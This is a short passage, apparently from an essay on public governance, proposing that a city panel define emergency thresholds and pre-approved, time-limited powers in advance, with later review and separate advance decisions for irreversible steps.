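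A city could reduce the conflict between speed and caution by asking a panel some of the questions in advance. The panel could decide what counts as an emergency, such as five deaths a week confirmed by the health service, which steps officials may then approve without it, and how soon that permission expires. Officials could then act within hours, and the panel would meet within weeks to decide whether to continue. This would not work for irreversible steps, because the panel would have nothing left to decide when it met. It would have to decide in advance whether any emergency could justify such steps.
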